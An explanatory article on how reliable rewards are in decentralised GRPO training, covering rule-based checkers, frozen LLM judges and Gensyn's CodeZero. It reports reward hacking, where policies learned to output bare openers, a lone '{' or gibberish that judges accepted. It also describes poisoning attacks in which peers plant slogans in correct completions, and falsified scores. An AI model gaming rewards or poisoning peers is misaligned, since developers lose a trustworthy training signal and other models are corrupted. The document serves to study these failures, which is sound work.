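# How Reliable Rewards Are in Decentralised Reinforcement Learning When Frozen LLM Judges or Fixed Rules Score the Answers

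## How rewards are produced when many machines train together

Decentralised reinforcement learning trains language models on machines that belong to different people. Each machine, or node, writes answers to problems, sends them to other nodes as plain text, and adjusts its own model according to which answers earned a reward. The reward is a number, usually 1 or 0, that a program assigns without human review. Everything the model learns in this phase depends on the reward, so if the program assigns it wrongly, the model learns the wrong thing. On an open network, some participants may want that to happen.

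### Training by reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question eight times will usually produce eight different answers. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Reinforcement learning can then train the model further without example answers to copy. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one full answer to a prompt is called a completion or, in some papers, a rollout.

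Rewards from fixed rules can be very effective. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a policy using only fixed rules to assign rewards and no human-written solutions during reinforcement learning. The policy's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training has to compare each reward with what the policy usually gets on that problem, because a correct answer should change the policy more on a problem it nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the usual reward with a second network about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second network's estimate with the average reward of several completions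 to the same prompt.

### One GRPO step

The policy first writes a group of completions to one prompt: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, often 8 in smaller experiments. An evaluator then gives each completion a reward. From these rewards the training software computes an advantage for each completion:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes a completion's tokens more probable if it scored above its group's mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scored below (a negative advantage). In practice, each step covers many prompts, and the full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

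Suppose the policy writes eight completions and the evaluator accepts one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so their mean is 0.125. When k of G completions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the population standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √7/8, or about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted completion about 2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each. If the evaluator had accepted four, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and each accepted completion would get 1.

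Some implementations instead use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 and is slightly larger. In groups of eight, this shrinks every advantage by about 6%. The sample standard deviation is the default in PyTorch, a software library researchers commonly use to write training code, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used it in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for a set of experiments on judge errors.

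| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted (population) | Advantage if rejected (population) | Advantage if accepted (sample) | Advantage if rejected (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal | no signal | no signal |

Much of the 2.65 comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the lone accepted completion would get an advantage of 0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the effect of omitting it, as the Dr. GRPO variant does, at nearly a factor of three for groups of eight. But a large advantage for one completion does not make the update from the whole group large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that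 with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its accepted and rejected completions. The standard deviation is 0.33 when the evaluator accepts one of eight completions and 0.5 when it accepts four, so an evenly split group moves the policy most.

When all the completions in a group get the same reward, the group doesn't change the model, because no reward is above or below the mean. Bay and Yearick calculate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way. Evaluator errors have a large effect in these groups. If all eight completions are wrong and the evaluator accepts one by mistake, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, when the group should have had no effect. If all eight are correct and the evaluator rejects one by mistake,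 that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. If the accepted completion has 300 tokens, all 300 get 2.65, including any in false starts or irrelevant remarks. Over thousands of completions this tends to even out, because irrelevant remarks appear in both rejected and accepted answers. It does not even out if someone arranges for the same remark to appear only in accepted answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a study of attacks on decentralised GRPO, attributes the method's vulnerability to this shared advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but Blagoev and colleagues expect their attacks to work against it too, because scoring each step still does not check every word.

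### Two kinds of evaluator

A rule-based checker is a fixed program that gives a completion a numerical score. For a mathematics problem, it compares the completion with a reference answer. For a programming task, it uses unit tests, which are short tests that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. DeepSeek-AI asked its policy to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a rule could find it, and ran submitted programs against prepared test cases. It also gave a second reward, with equal weight, to completions that placed their reasoning between the required tags. Blagoev and colleagues describe a common stricter form, in which a completion earns the full reward if both the format and the answer are right, and nothing otherwise. Neither rule assesses the reasoning, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the argument before it is sound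 or nonsensical.

Rules of this kind need an answer that a program can recognise. Where a correct answer can take many forms, developers often use a language model as the judge, which is called frozen if its weights stay the same throughout training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a function of the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. It returns YES or NO, which the training software converts to 1 or 0. Other judges return a graded score or work without a reference answer. In CodeZero, for instance, a frozen model scores code without running it. In all these cases the judge processes the text of the response, so wording that has no bearing on correctness can affect the verdict, far more than it can with an answer-matching rule.

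Freezing the judge keeps the scoring standard the same throughout training, so a reward at step 300 means what it meant at step 10. Two nodes with the same frozen judge can also reach the same verdict on the same completion, though they may disagree if the judge samples its words at random. Developers can test a frozen judge before training and expect the results to hold, provided its instructions and sampling settings stay fixed along with its weights. Lyu and colleagues kept the instructions and settings unchanged between their advance tests and their training runs for this reason.

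Freezing a judge also freezes its errors. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a policy exploit a judge, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the first trick to take hold by the time the exploitation counted as established. A policy has time to learn to exploit a flaw that stays in place for hundreds of rewards. *DeepSeekMath* explores the opposite approach. It keeps training the reward model (a network trained to score answers) on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data, because an old reward model might no longer suffice for a policy that has changed. On a network of independent nodes, every such update would also require all the nodes to switch versions together. DeepSeek-AI used only rules for reasoning problems, because it had observed that policies learn to exploit neural reward models in large training runs and because retraining such models takes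 additional resources.

An evaluator's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects. When Blagoev and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge a set of good solutions from a standard dataset, it accepted 74.75% of them, an FNR of about 25%. The FPR depends on which wrong answers the evaluator is tested on. A judge that rarely accepts ordinary mistakes may still accept one odd string most of the time, so Lyu and colleagues measured a separate FPR for each of 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response.

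When problems are hard, an evaluator with low error rates can still reward many wrong answers. Suppose a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, and the evaluator is right 95% of the time, with an FPR and an FNR of 5% each. Of 400 completions, 20 are correct, and the evaluator accepts 19 of those. It also accepts 19 of the 380 wrong ones, so half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

### Training by exchanged text

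Machines that train one model together usually exchange gradients (the computed changes to the weights), which are as large as the model itself. This is practical inside a data centre but slow over home internet connections. GRPO lets machines exchange less data, because most of its work can be generating completions, which are just text. Each machine can generate completions separately, share them with the others, and compute its own updates from the combined set.

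*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), from Gensyn, which builds software for decentralised training. In each round, a node draws some questions, generates several completions for each, and broadcasts a selection. A broadcast contains the question, its correct answer, the completions, and a note on how to check them. The node then builds a training set from both its own completions and other nodes' broadcasts, scores the set with its own evaluator, and updates its model. It treats the imported text as if its own policy had produced it, no matter how unlikely that policy was to do so.

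In a controlled test with eight small models on generated puzzles, nodes that took half their training data from others accumulated 94% more reward than nodes that trained alone. Taking three quarters from others still beat training alone but did worse than taking half, and performance fluctuated during training. Amico and colleagues suspect that strong models were learning from weak models' answers. They also removed an early reward for correct formatting because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. Bad behaviour that earns reward could presumably spread the same way.

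Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In vertical training, nodes answer different prompts, and each node writes the whole group of completions for every prompt it chooses. In horizontal training, all nodes answer the same prompts and each writes a share of every group. With four nodes, 32 prompts and 12 completions per prompt, each node writes 96 completions either way. A vertical node writes 12 for each of 8 prompts, while a horizontal node writes 3 for each of the 32. The advantage formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a vertical node, which writes the whole group, can choose the completions that its best one is compared with. A horizontal node's completions are also compared with those of its peers. SAPO is vertical by this definition.

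Training is homogeneous if every node's model has the same weights, and heterogeneous if the weights or even the model designs differ, as SAPO permits. In a homogeneous network, a node can run a completion it receives through its own model to check whether that model could plausibly have produced it. This test proves little in a heterogeneous network, because one model may often write text that another would almost never write.

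### Who computes the score

Under local evaluation, each node scores every completion it trains on, including those it receives from other nodes. SAPO works this way, as does the main setting that Blagoev and colleagues attack. No node has to rely on another's scores, but each must run the evaluator on everything it uses. This takes very little compute for an answer match and considerably more for a judge with billions of weights. Each node also needs the reference answers. Blagoev and colleagues assume that every node has access to the training data with the correct answers in it. In SAPO as Amico and colleagues describe it, the reference answer arrives in the same message as the completions, so checking a completion against it shows only that it matches the answer its sender supplied.

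Scoring takes the least computation when the sender scores its own completions and reports the scores with the text. Receivers can then train immediately, but they have to trust the scores, and a sender with something to gain can report any score. In vertical training, that sender would control every reward in the group.

A central evaluator avoids the duplicated work and the self-reported scores. Nodes submit completions, and one party that holds the reference answers returns or publishes the rewards. Blagoev and colleagues consider a related set-up that withholds the answers and the reward function from the nodes, so that no node can earn rewards by copying the answers. But the network then depends on one party. Its mistakes affect every model at once, and nobody else can check its honesty without the answers.

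### Four causes of a bad reward

An evaluator can produce wrong rewards even when every machine runs it honestly. Lyu and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a blind hand audit of 200 responses and found five disagreements, all of them correct answers that the checker rejected because the policy had not put them in a box. Scoring on many machines does not correct this kind of honest evaluator error if they all run the same evaluator, because every copy would reject the same five answers.

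Gaming by the policy, or reward hacking, starts from such errors and makes them frequent. In one run that Zhao and colleagues report, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution", because the judge, a model with 72 billion weights, kept accepting them. The policy first produces such an opener by chance, the judge accepts it, and the training update makes it more likely. Gaming therefore differs from ordinary judging errors in that it becomes more frequent over time. Lyu and colleagues use this distinction, counting a pattern as exploited only when its share of wrongly accepted answers is at least five percentage points above the starting level in two successive tests.

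A poisoned completion comes from a peer who wants other people's models to learn some behaviour. In an example from Blagoev and colleagues, the reasoning opens with an irrelevant slogan, but the arithmetic after it is sound and the final answer is right. The checker correctly follows its rule and gives the full reward, but this does harm because the reward also applies to the slogan. Honest nodes that rescore the completion with the same rule will all get the same result, so their agreement is no evidence that the text is safe to learn from.

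A dishonest person running an evaluator can report a different score from the one it returned, even when the evaluation method is sound and the text looks normal. In a group of eight failed completions, changing one score from 0 to 1 gives that completion an advantage of 2.65. This affects only nodes that train on someone else's scores, whether the sender's or a central party's, and not nodes that compute their own rewards against reference answers they have reason to trust.

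## CodeZero: a frozen model that scores code without running it

RL Swarm is free software from Gensyn that lets volunteers train language models together over the internet, on anything from a home laptop to a data-centre GPU. Its earlier tasks had answers that a short program could check. In November 2025 Gensyn moved the network to programming tasks, under the name CodeZero, and began using a frozen language model to score the answers. The model reads each program and estimates whether it would work, but the program is never run.

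### From checkable puzzles to code

The announcement of the first version, Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, describes nodes working on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Each node ran the same small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and worked on each problem in three stages. The model first solved the problem alone, then commented on its peers' answers, and finally voted for the answer most of them were likely to prefer before writing a final version. The reward was a weighted sum of scores from fixed rules for formatting and correctness. A node was rewarded for its vote only if the chosen answer was mathematically correct, so nodes could not earn that part of the reward by agreeing on a wrong answer.

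Gensyn later rebuilt the software on GenRL, its own framework for training of this kind. According to Gensyn's *Introducing RL Swarm’s new backend*, this gave the swarm access to Reasoning Gym, an open-source library of more than 100 training environments. Its generators produce new puzzles on request, and matching verifiers check the answers.

Gensyn's *How It Works*, a page in the software's documentation, gives 12 November 2025 as the date of the switch from Reasoning Gym to CodeZero. Volunteers kept their node identities and connection to the network, but the kind of task changed, and the reward was now based on a model's prediction instead of a symbolic check.

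### How the earlier swarm shared its answers

Gensyn used the Reasoning Gym swarm to demonstrate SAPO, its method of training each node on a mix of its own and other nodes' completions. In the version that Amico and colleagues tested, each question a node takes from the shared pool comes with its whole group of completions.

Each node decides how to choose from the pool and can drop whatever its owner does not want. SAPO also allows humans to write the shared answers. Amico and colleagues present this as an opportunity, but it also means that an attacker could write a completion by hand.

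The controlled experiment ran eight copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, each on its own GPU, for 2,000 rounds. The questions came from nine kinds of Reasoning Gym puzzle, including base conversion, propositional logic and calendar arithmetic. Each model wrote eight completions per question. Reasoning Gym's verifier scored a completion 1 if it found the correct answer in the text and 0 otherwise, apart from partial credit in a few special cases. Each node trained on eight questions per round, or 64 completions, whatever the mixture.

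| Own questions / received questions | Total reward, all nodes and rounds | Gain over training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 561.79 | none |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

At 4 / 4, nodes did best while writing only half as many completions as solo nodes. But before drawing from the pool, the sharing nodes discarded every group in which all the completions had earned the same reward, since such groups provide no training signal, while solo nodes trained on all their own groups. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of seeing other models' answers from the benefit of choosing more useful ones. One reason Amico and colleagues suspect for the weaker result at 2 / 6 is that the pool got worse because nodes took a lot from it and put little in.

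Gensyn then tried the method in an open demonstration with thousands of volunteer-run nodes, which used different hardware and models. After each round, a node requested a test from a central service, which sent it a random Reasoning Gym puzzle and scored its single answer with the library's verifier. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion weights did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, a count that Amico and colleagues adjusted for nodes joining and leaving. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion weights did about equally well in the swarm and alone. Nodes drew from the pool at random without discarding the uninformative groups, and Amico and colleagues think better selection might help the stronger models too.

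The central service did the scoring for both results with fixed rules, so neither depends on rewards that the volunteers' machines reported. A volunteer could still have answered the test questions with a model other than the registered one.

Gensyn's *Releases*, the log of the software's versions, records in late September 2025 that many nodes were putting malformed data into the network's shared storage. Gensyn responded with stricter checks on data types, to stop "bad actors" from crashing it. In October, one update let a node continue a round with only its own data after an error, and another caught more errors from malicious data. These changes keep the software running, but none addresses the content of a well-formed completion, which is where someone would put a behaviour for other models to learn.

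### One round of CodeZero

CodeZero divides the work among three roles. Proposers write problems, solvers answer them and learn, and evaluators assign the rewards. The environment's documentation page, Gensyn's *CodeZero*, sets out seven steps:

1. A proposer writes a programming problem and unit tests for it.
2. A solver draws a problem from the proposers or from MBPP and CodeContests, two existing collections of programming problems that serve as a reserve.
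3. The solver writes completions and exchanges them with other solvers.
4. A frozen evaluator reads the completions and assesses their structure, formatting and likely correctness.
5. The software combines these assessments into one reward.
6. The proposer adjusts the difficulty according to how often solvers succeed.
7. Each solver updates its own model with GRPO.

Problems have five levels of difficulty, and the solvers' success rate determines when the level changes. Since CodeZero doesn't run the code, "success" presumably means a good score from the evaluator. If so, the evaluator's errors affect both what the solvers learn from the current problems and which problems they get next.

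As an invented example, an evaluator might accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 20% of correct ones. When solvers get half the problems right, it accepts half of the programs, and 80% of those are correct. If the proposer then moves to problems that solvers get right only 10% of the time, the evaluator accepts 26% of the programs, and about 69% of those are wrong. Even when the solvers fail every problem, their measured success rate is 20%, so a proposer that makes problems easier only when the measured rate falls below 20% will never do so. Gensyn does not give the actual thresholds in its documentation.

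### The parts of the reward

Gensyn's launch post for the environment, also titled *CodeZero*, describes the reward as a single score built from several light checks, including whether the code is valid, how it is formatted and how well it fits the problem statement. A fixed rule could handle some of these checks. For example, a parser can confirm that a text is valid Python without running it. It is harder to tell whether the program would pass its tests, and CodeZero relies on the frozen model's estimate for that.

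Gensyn's descriptions of this arrangement do not quite agree. The CodeZero documentation page refers to both "model-based reward functions" and a "rule-based evaluator". These may be compatible, since the launch post describes a rule-based reward function guided by a model's feedback. However, *How It Works* says CodeZero uses "model-based or execution-based" rewards, while the CodeZero page and the launch post both rule out execution.

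Gensyn gives neither the weights of the reward's parts nor the evaluator's prompt in its documentation, its launch post or *RL Swarm*, the README for its public code repository. The weights would show how much reward a solver can collect without solving the problem, and the prompt would show exactly what the model has to judge.

Even a small weight on formatting can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose formatting counts for 0.2, structure for 0.2 and predicted correctness for 0.6, and the evaluator judges all eight completions in a group to be wrong. Seven have perfect formatting and structure and score 0.4. The eighth has perfect structure but the wrong formatting and scores 0.2. The mean is 0.375 and the population standard deviation is about 0.066, so the seven get an advantage of 0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65. Seven correct programs and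 one wrong program would get the same advantages under a plain right-or-wrong reward. The advantages would also be the same if formatting counted for only 0.02, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, this group would have had no effect, since all eight programs failed. With the composite reward, it pushes the policy towards good formatting as strongly as another group might push it towards correctness. Bay and Yearick's figure for mathematics problems suggests that such groups could be common. If CodeZero's evaluator returns graded estimates, small random differences between them would also become full-sized advantages. The SAPO experiment had no formatting reward, so it avoided the formatting problem.

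### Which model judges, and on whose machine

Gensyn's own sources also disagree about the evaluator.

| | Documentation | README | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator model | Qwen 3 (4B) | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | not named |
| Solver models | Qwen 2.5 Coder (0.5B and 1.5B) | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct | not named |
| Where the evaluator runs | usually a "hosted service" | not stated, but users run solvers | "a local model" |

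The B stands for billions of weights. An evaluator with 4 billion would be well over twice the size of the largest solver. One with 1.5 billion would match the larger solver in the documentation in both size and model family, so it might make many of the same mistakes. Gensyn may have changed the evaluator and updated only one of the two sources.

The disagreement over where the evaluator runs matters more for manipulation. Gensyn's *Welcome* introduces the developer documentation, whose section on node management has a table that assigns solvers to community nodes and evaluators to a hosted service. Advanced users can set up the other roles themselves. If the hosted service assigned the rewards in practice, volunteers did not score one another's completions independently, and everyone had to trust whoever ran the service. If "a local model" means a copy on each node, nobody had to trust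 a reported score, but each volunteer's computer had to run a second language model. "Local" could also mean that the evaluator runs on Gensyn's own machines rather than through another company's service.

Either way, a program that looks correct to the evaluator and is not would usually earn its reward on every node.

Some of these pages also conflict on whether CodeZero is still running. The documentation's CodeZero page describes it as the active environment. As of May 2026, Gensyn stated at the top of the README that no official swarms were running, but further down still described CodeZero as running on its test network. The documentation's main page on the software is now titled *RL Swarm (Paused)*, and the welcome page lists the software among products that Gensyn no longer actively maintains. Most likely Gensyn stopped the official runs and left the older descriptions in place. Volunteers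 can still join swarms that other people run.

### Why the nodes do not run the code

Gensyn gives safety and scalability as its reasons for not executing submissions. A solver receives programs from strangers' computers, and a program run with the solver's permissions could do anything the solver's own software can do. A node keeps a file with its network identity in the software's folder, and its owner may have entered an access token for uploading models to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A hostile program could steal both. Even without an attacker, a small model could write a program that loops forever or uses up all the memory.

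A sandbox reduces these risks by isolating a program from the rest of the machine. ganler's *Code-R1*, a public project for training models to write code, ran code in a sandbox to produce rewards. But every volunteer would have to install a sandbox and keep it secure, on Windows, Linux or macOS. Gensyn offers one version of RL Swarm that runs in Docker, which provides some isolation, and another that runs directly from a script.

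The scalability argument is weaker if scalability means using less compute. Tests for a short exercise usually finish in a fraction of a second, whereas a model with billions of weights has to process the whole program to score it. However, avoiding execution means Gensyn does not have to support a secure sandbox on thousands of different machines.

Another reason to score code without running it is that good tests are hard to come by. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeScaler* that the supply and reliability of test cases limit how far training on test results can go, and they propose a reward model built to score code without execution. CodeZero's proposers write tests for their own problems, so tests are not in short supply there, though they may be wrong. Gensyn does not mention training CodeZero's evaluator specially for its task, and both candidate models have the names of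 general Qwen releases.

Because the code is not run, the reward is a guess about what it would do. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, observes that language models learn from large amounts of static source code but get little supervision about how that code behaves when it runs. An evaluator trained this way may be better at recognising code that resembles correct programs than at working out what a particular program does.

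### A wrong program that looks right

Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A solver writes this:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    largest = second = float("-inf")
    for n in nums:
        if n > largest:
            second = largest
            largest = n
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return second
```

The program is tidy and uses a familiar method, going through the list once and keeping the two highest values so far. It correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 7 for [10, 4, 7], but for [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3. The first 5 becomes the largest value. The second 5 is not greater than the largest, so the program checks the `elif` condition, where 5 is greater than minus infinity and becomes the second-largest value. The 3 then changes nothing. Changing that condition to `second < n < largest`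 fixes the error.

Running the program on [5, 5, 3] exposes the mistake. An evaluator that only reads the code has to connect the word "distinct" in the problem with one condition in the loop, construct a list that repeats its highest number, and trace two variables through it. A code comment stating that duplicates are ignored might change the evaluator's verdict, but it wouldn't affect a test result. If the proposer's tests contain no repeated highest number, the program would pass them, so even an evaluator that predicted the test results perfectly would accept it.

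Suppose a solver writes eight equally well-formatted completions, four with this mistake and four without. A test with a repeated highest number would give each correct program an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If the evaluator accepts all eight, they get equal rewards and the policy learns nothing about duplicates. If the evaluator rejects only one program, a correct one that looks unusual because its whole body is `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, that program would get an advantage of −2.65 and each of the four wrong programs would get 0.38, so the update would make the mistake more likely.

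### No accuracy figure for the evaluator

Gensyn has not published how often CodeZero's evaluator makes such mistakes. The documentation, the README and the launch post give no accuracy figure for either candidate model. The documentation names two performance measures, the average result over k attempts and the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, but both describe the solvers. Unless Gensyn runs the code separately to calculate these measures, they also depend on the evaluator's verdicts, so a solver that had learned to fool the evaluator would appear to be improving.

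Blagoev et al. and Zhao et al. both found errors in judges more than three times the size of the larger CodeZero candidate, which is a reason for caution. Those results don't give an error rate for CodeZero because its tasks and prompts are different, but a much smaller model needs its own evidence of reliability before anyone relies on it.

Gensyn could collect that evidence without having volunteers run untrusted code. MBPP and CodeContests come with test cases, so Gensyn could have solvers answer a sample of those problems, run the programs in one secure sandbox, and compare the results with the evaluator's predictions. This would give false-positive and false-negative rates, to the extent that the tests are correct. Gensyn would have to repeat the measurement later in training, because rewarding wrong programs that the evaluator accepts makes them more common. An error rate measured on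 the solvers' first attempts could be far too low by the end.

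## Checkers for mathematics and code, and what their errors do to training

Gensyn has not published error rates for CodeZero's evaluator, but other researchers have measured error rates for mathematics checkers and unit tests, and have trained models on the faulty rewards. The error rate alone poorly predicts how much the errors harm training. A model can still train well when its checker rejects one correct answer in ten, but a checker that accepts hardly any wrong answers at the start of training can ruin the model.

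### How a rule matches an answer

A rule-based checker for mathematics first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "Final answer:", and then compares it with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare characters, so they treat `\frac{1}{2}` and `0.5` as different answers. Better ones parse the LaTeX (the notation in which models write formulas), so that they can compare both answers as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal.

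*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three widely used checkers. The one in Verl, a library for reinforcement learning, mostly matches strings, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face parse LaTeX. Parsing helps, but it does not catch every equivalent form. In one problem, the reference answer was π/4 and the rule rejected a model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the reference answer was C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, meaning the number of ways to choose four things from n. The rule rejected the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A program not written to handle this notation could easily read the reference as a variable raised to the fourth power.

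Suppose a policy writes eight completions to the angle problem. Two give π/4, two give 45°, and four are wrong. The checker accepts only the π/4 answers, which get an advantage of 1.73 each. The answers in degrees get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones, so the update discourages correct reasoning because of the answer's unit.

### How many correct answers the rules reject

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected answers from several models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They later added WebInstruct-Verified, a set that covers physics, finance and other fields. The table shows each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, on answers written by a strong 32-billion-parameter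 reasoning model. The FNR is 100% minus the recall.

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The rules made few mistakes in the other direction. On every dataset, at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

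The rules had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because only strong models solve the harder problems, and the rules misjudge answers to those problems more often. A checker's false-negative rate could therefore rise during training as the policy improves.

The choice of checker also matters on a network where each node does its own scoring. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker accepted 88% of the correct answers and the Verl checker 78%, so they must have disagreed on at least a tenth of them. Two honest nodes using different checkers would train on different rewards for the same text.

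### More accurate judges, mixed results

A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4, so Huang and colleagues added one as a second stage after the rule-based checker. The rule's acceptances are reliable, so the frozen judge checks only the answers the rule rejects. One judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accepted on average 49% of the correct answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning a copy of this judge on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

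They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using GRPO with different evaluators. The first two rows below give the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

| Training set | Before training | Rule alone | Rule + fine-tuned judge | Rule + another judge |
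|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.3 (same judge before fine-tuning) |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 (general-verifier) |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 (general-verifier) |

On DeepscaleR, the untuned judge improved the result by 2.3 points over the rule alone, but training took about a quarter longer. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate but gave a smaller gain, and on the other two datasets it did worse than having no judge. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy ended slightly below where it started.

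At each checkpoint, GPT-4o rescored a sample of the policy's answers. Its scores stayed close to the rewards for about the first 450 steps on DeepscaleR, but then the rewards jumped while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. In separate tests, the untuned judge also accepted empty symbols such as "{" about 24% of the time and gibberish about 21% of the time, yet the policy trained with it did not exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to do so. Lyu and colleagues did see a policy exploit the untuned judge in their runs, though less often than the fine-tuned one.

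High accuracy alone does not make a judge exploitable. General-verifier, which other researchers had trained for the same task, was more accurate than either version of the small DeepSeek judge and gave the best results on two datasets. Another judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first. In a DeepscaleR run with that judge, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Huang and colleagues give one score per setting and no margin of error, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, though the collapse after step 450 is much harder to explain that way.

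### Why random errors leave the ranking intact

The damage depends largely on whether a policy can influence when the errors happen. Random errors are the easy case. Suppose a share *a* of a policy's completions is correct. The evaluator accepts 1 − FNR of those, and it accepts FPR of the rest. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is

expected observed reward = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR
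= FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × a

With an FPR of 5%, an FNR of 15% and a true accuracy of 30%, the observed accuracy is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.29, or 29%. This is close to the true accuracy only because the errors nearly cancel out. Out of 100 completions, the evaluator rejects 4.5 correct ones and accepts 3.5 wrong ones on average. If the true accuracy were 80%, the observed accuracy would be 69%.

Training depends more on differences in reward than on the average reward. If a second policy has a true accuracy of 40%, its observed reward is 37%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8 but keeps its direction. In general, the errors multiply every gap by 1 − FPR − FNR. When FPR and FNR add up to less than 1, the better policy still gets a higher reward. At exactly 1, all policies get the same reward, and above 1 the worse policy gets a higher one.

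*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO and supports it with controlled experiments. Wrong answers take over above the threshold and die out below it, where noise mainly affects how long this takes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use separate FPR and FNR estimates to correct the training signal, and report that both corrections they tried improved reasoning.

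### How much random error training tolerated

The threshold is a poor guide to how well a model will do after a fixed amount of training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the collection of short Python problems that CodeZero also uses. They trained on 374 problems, with 16 completions per prompt, and tested on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that a program passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no proper code block.

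The main experiment sometimes flipped the test results for a whole group, so that every pass became a fail and every fail a pass. Whether to flip them was decided at random each time the policy encountered a problem. Evaluation always used the true results.

| Chance of flipping the group | Highest test score, average over runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
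| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

These are the best scores each run reached. Plesner and colleagues also compared the runs at two fixed points late in training, where the average loss was below one percentage point with up to 20% noise and about two points with 30%. These estimates are quite uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

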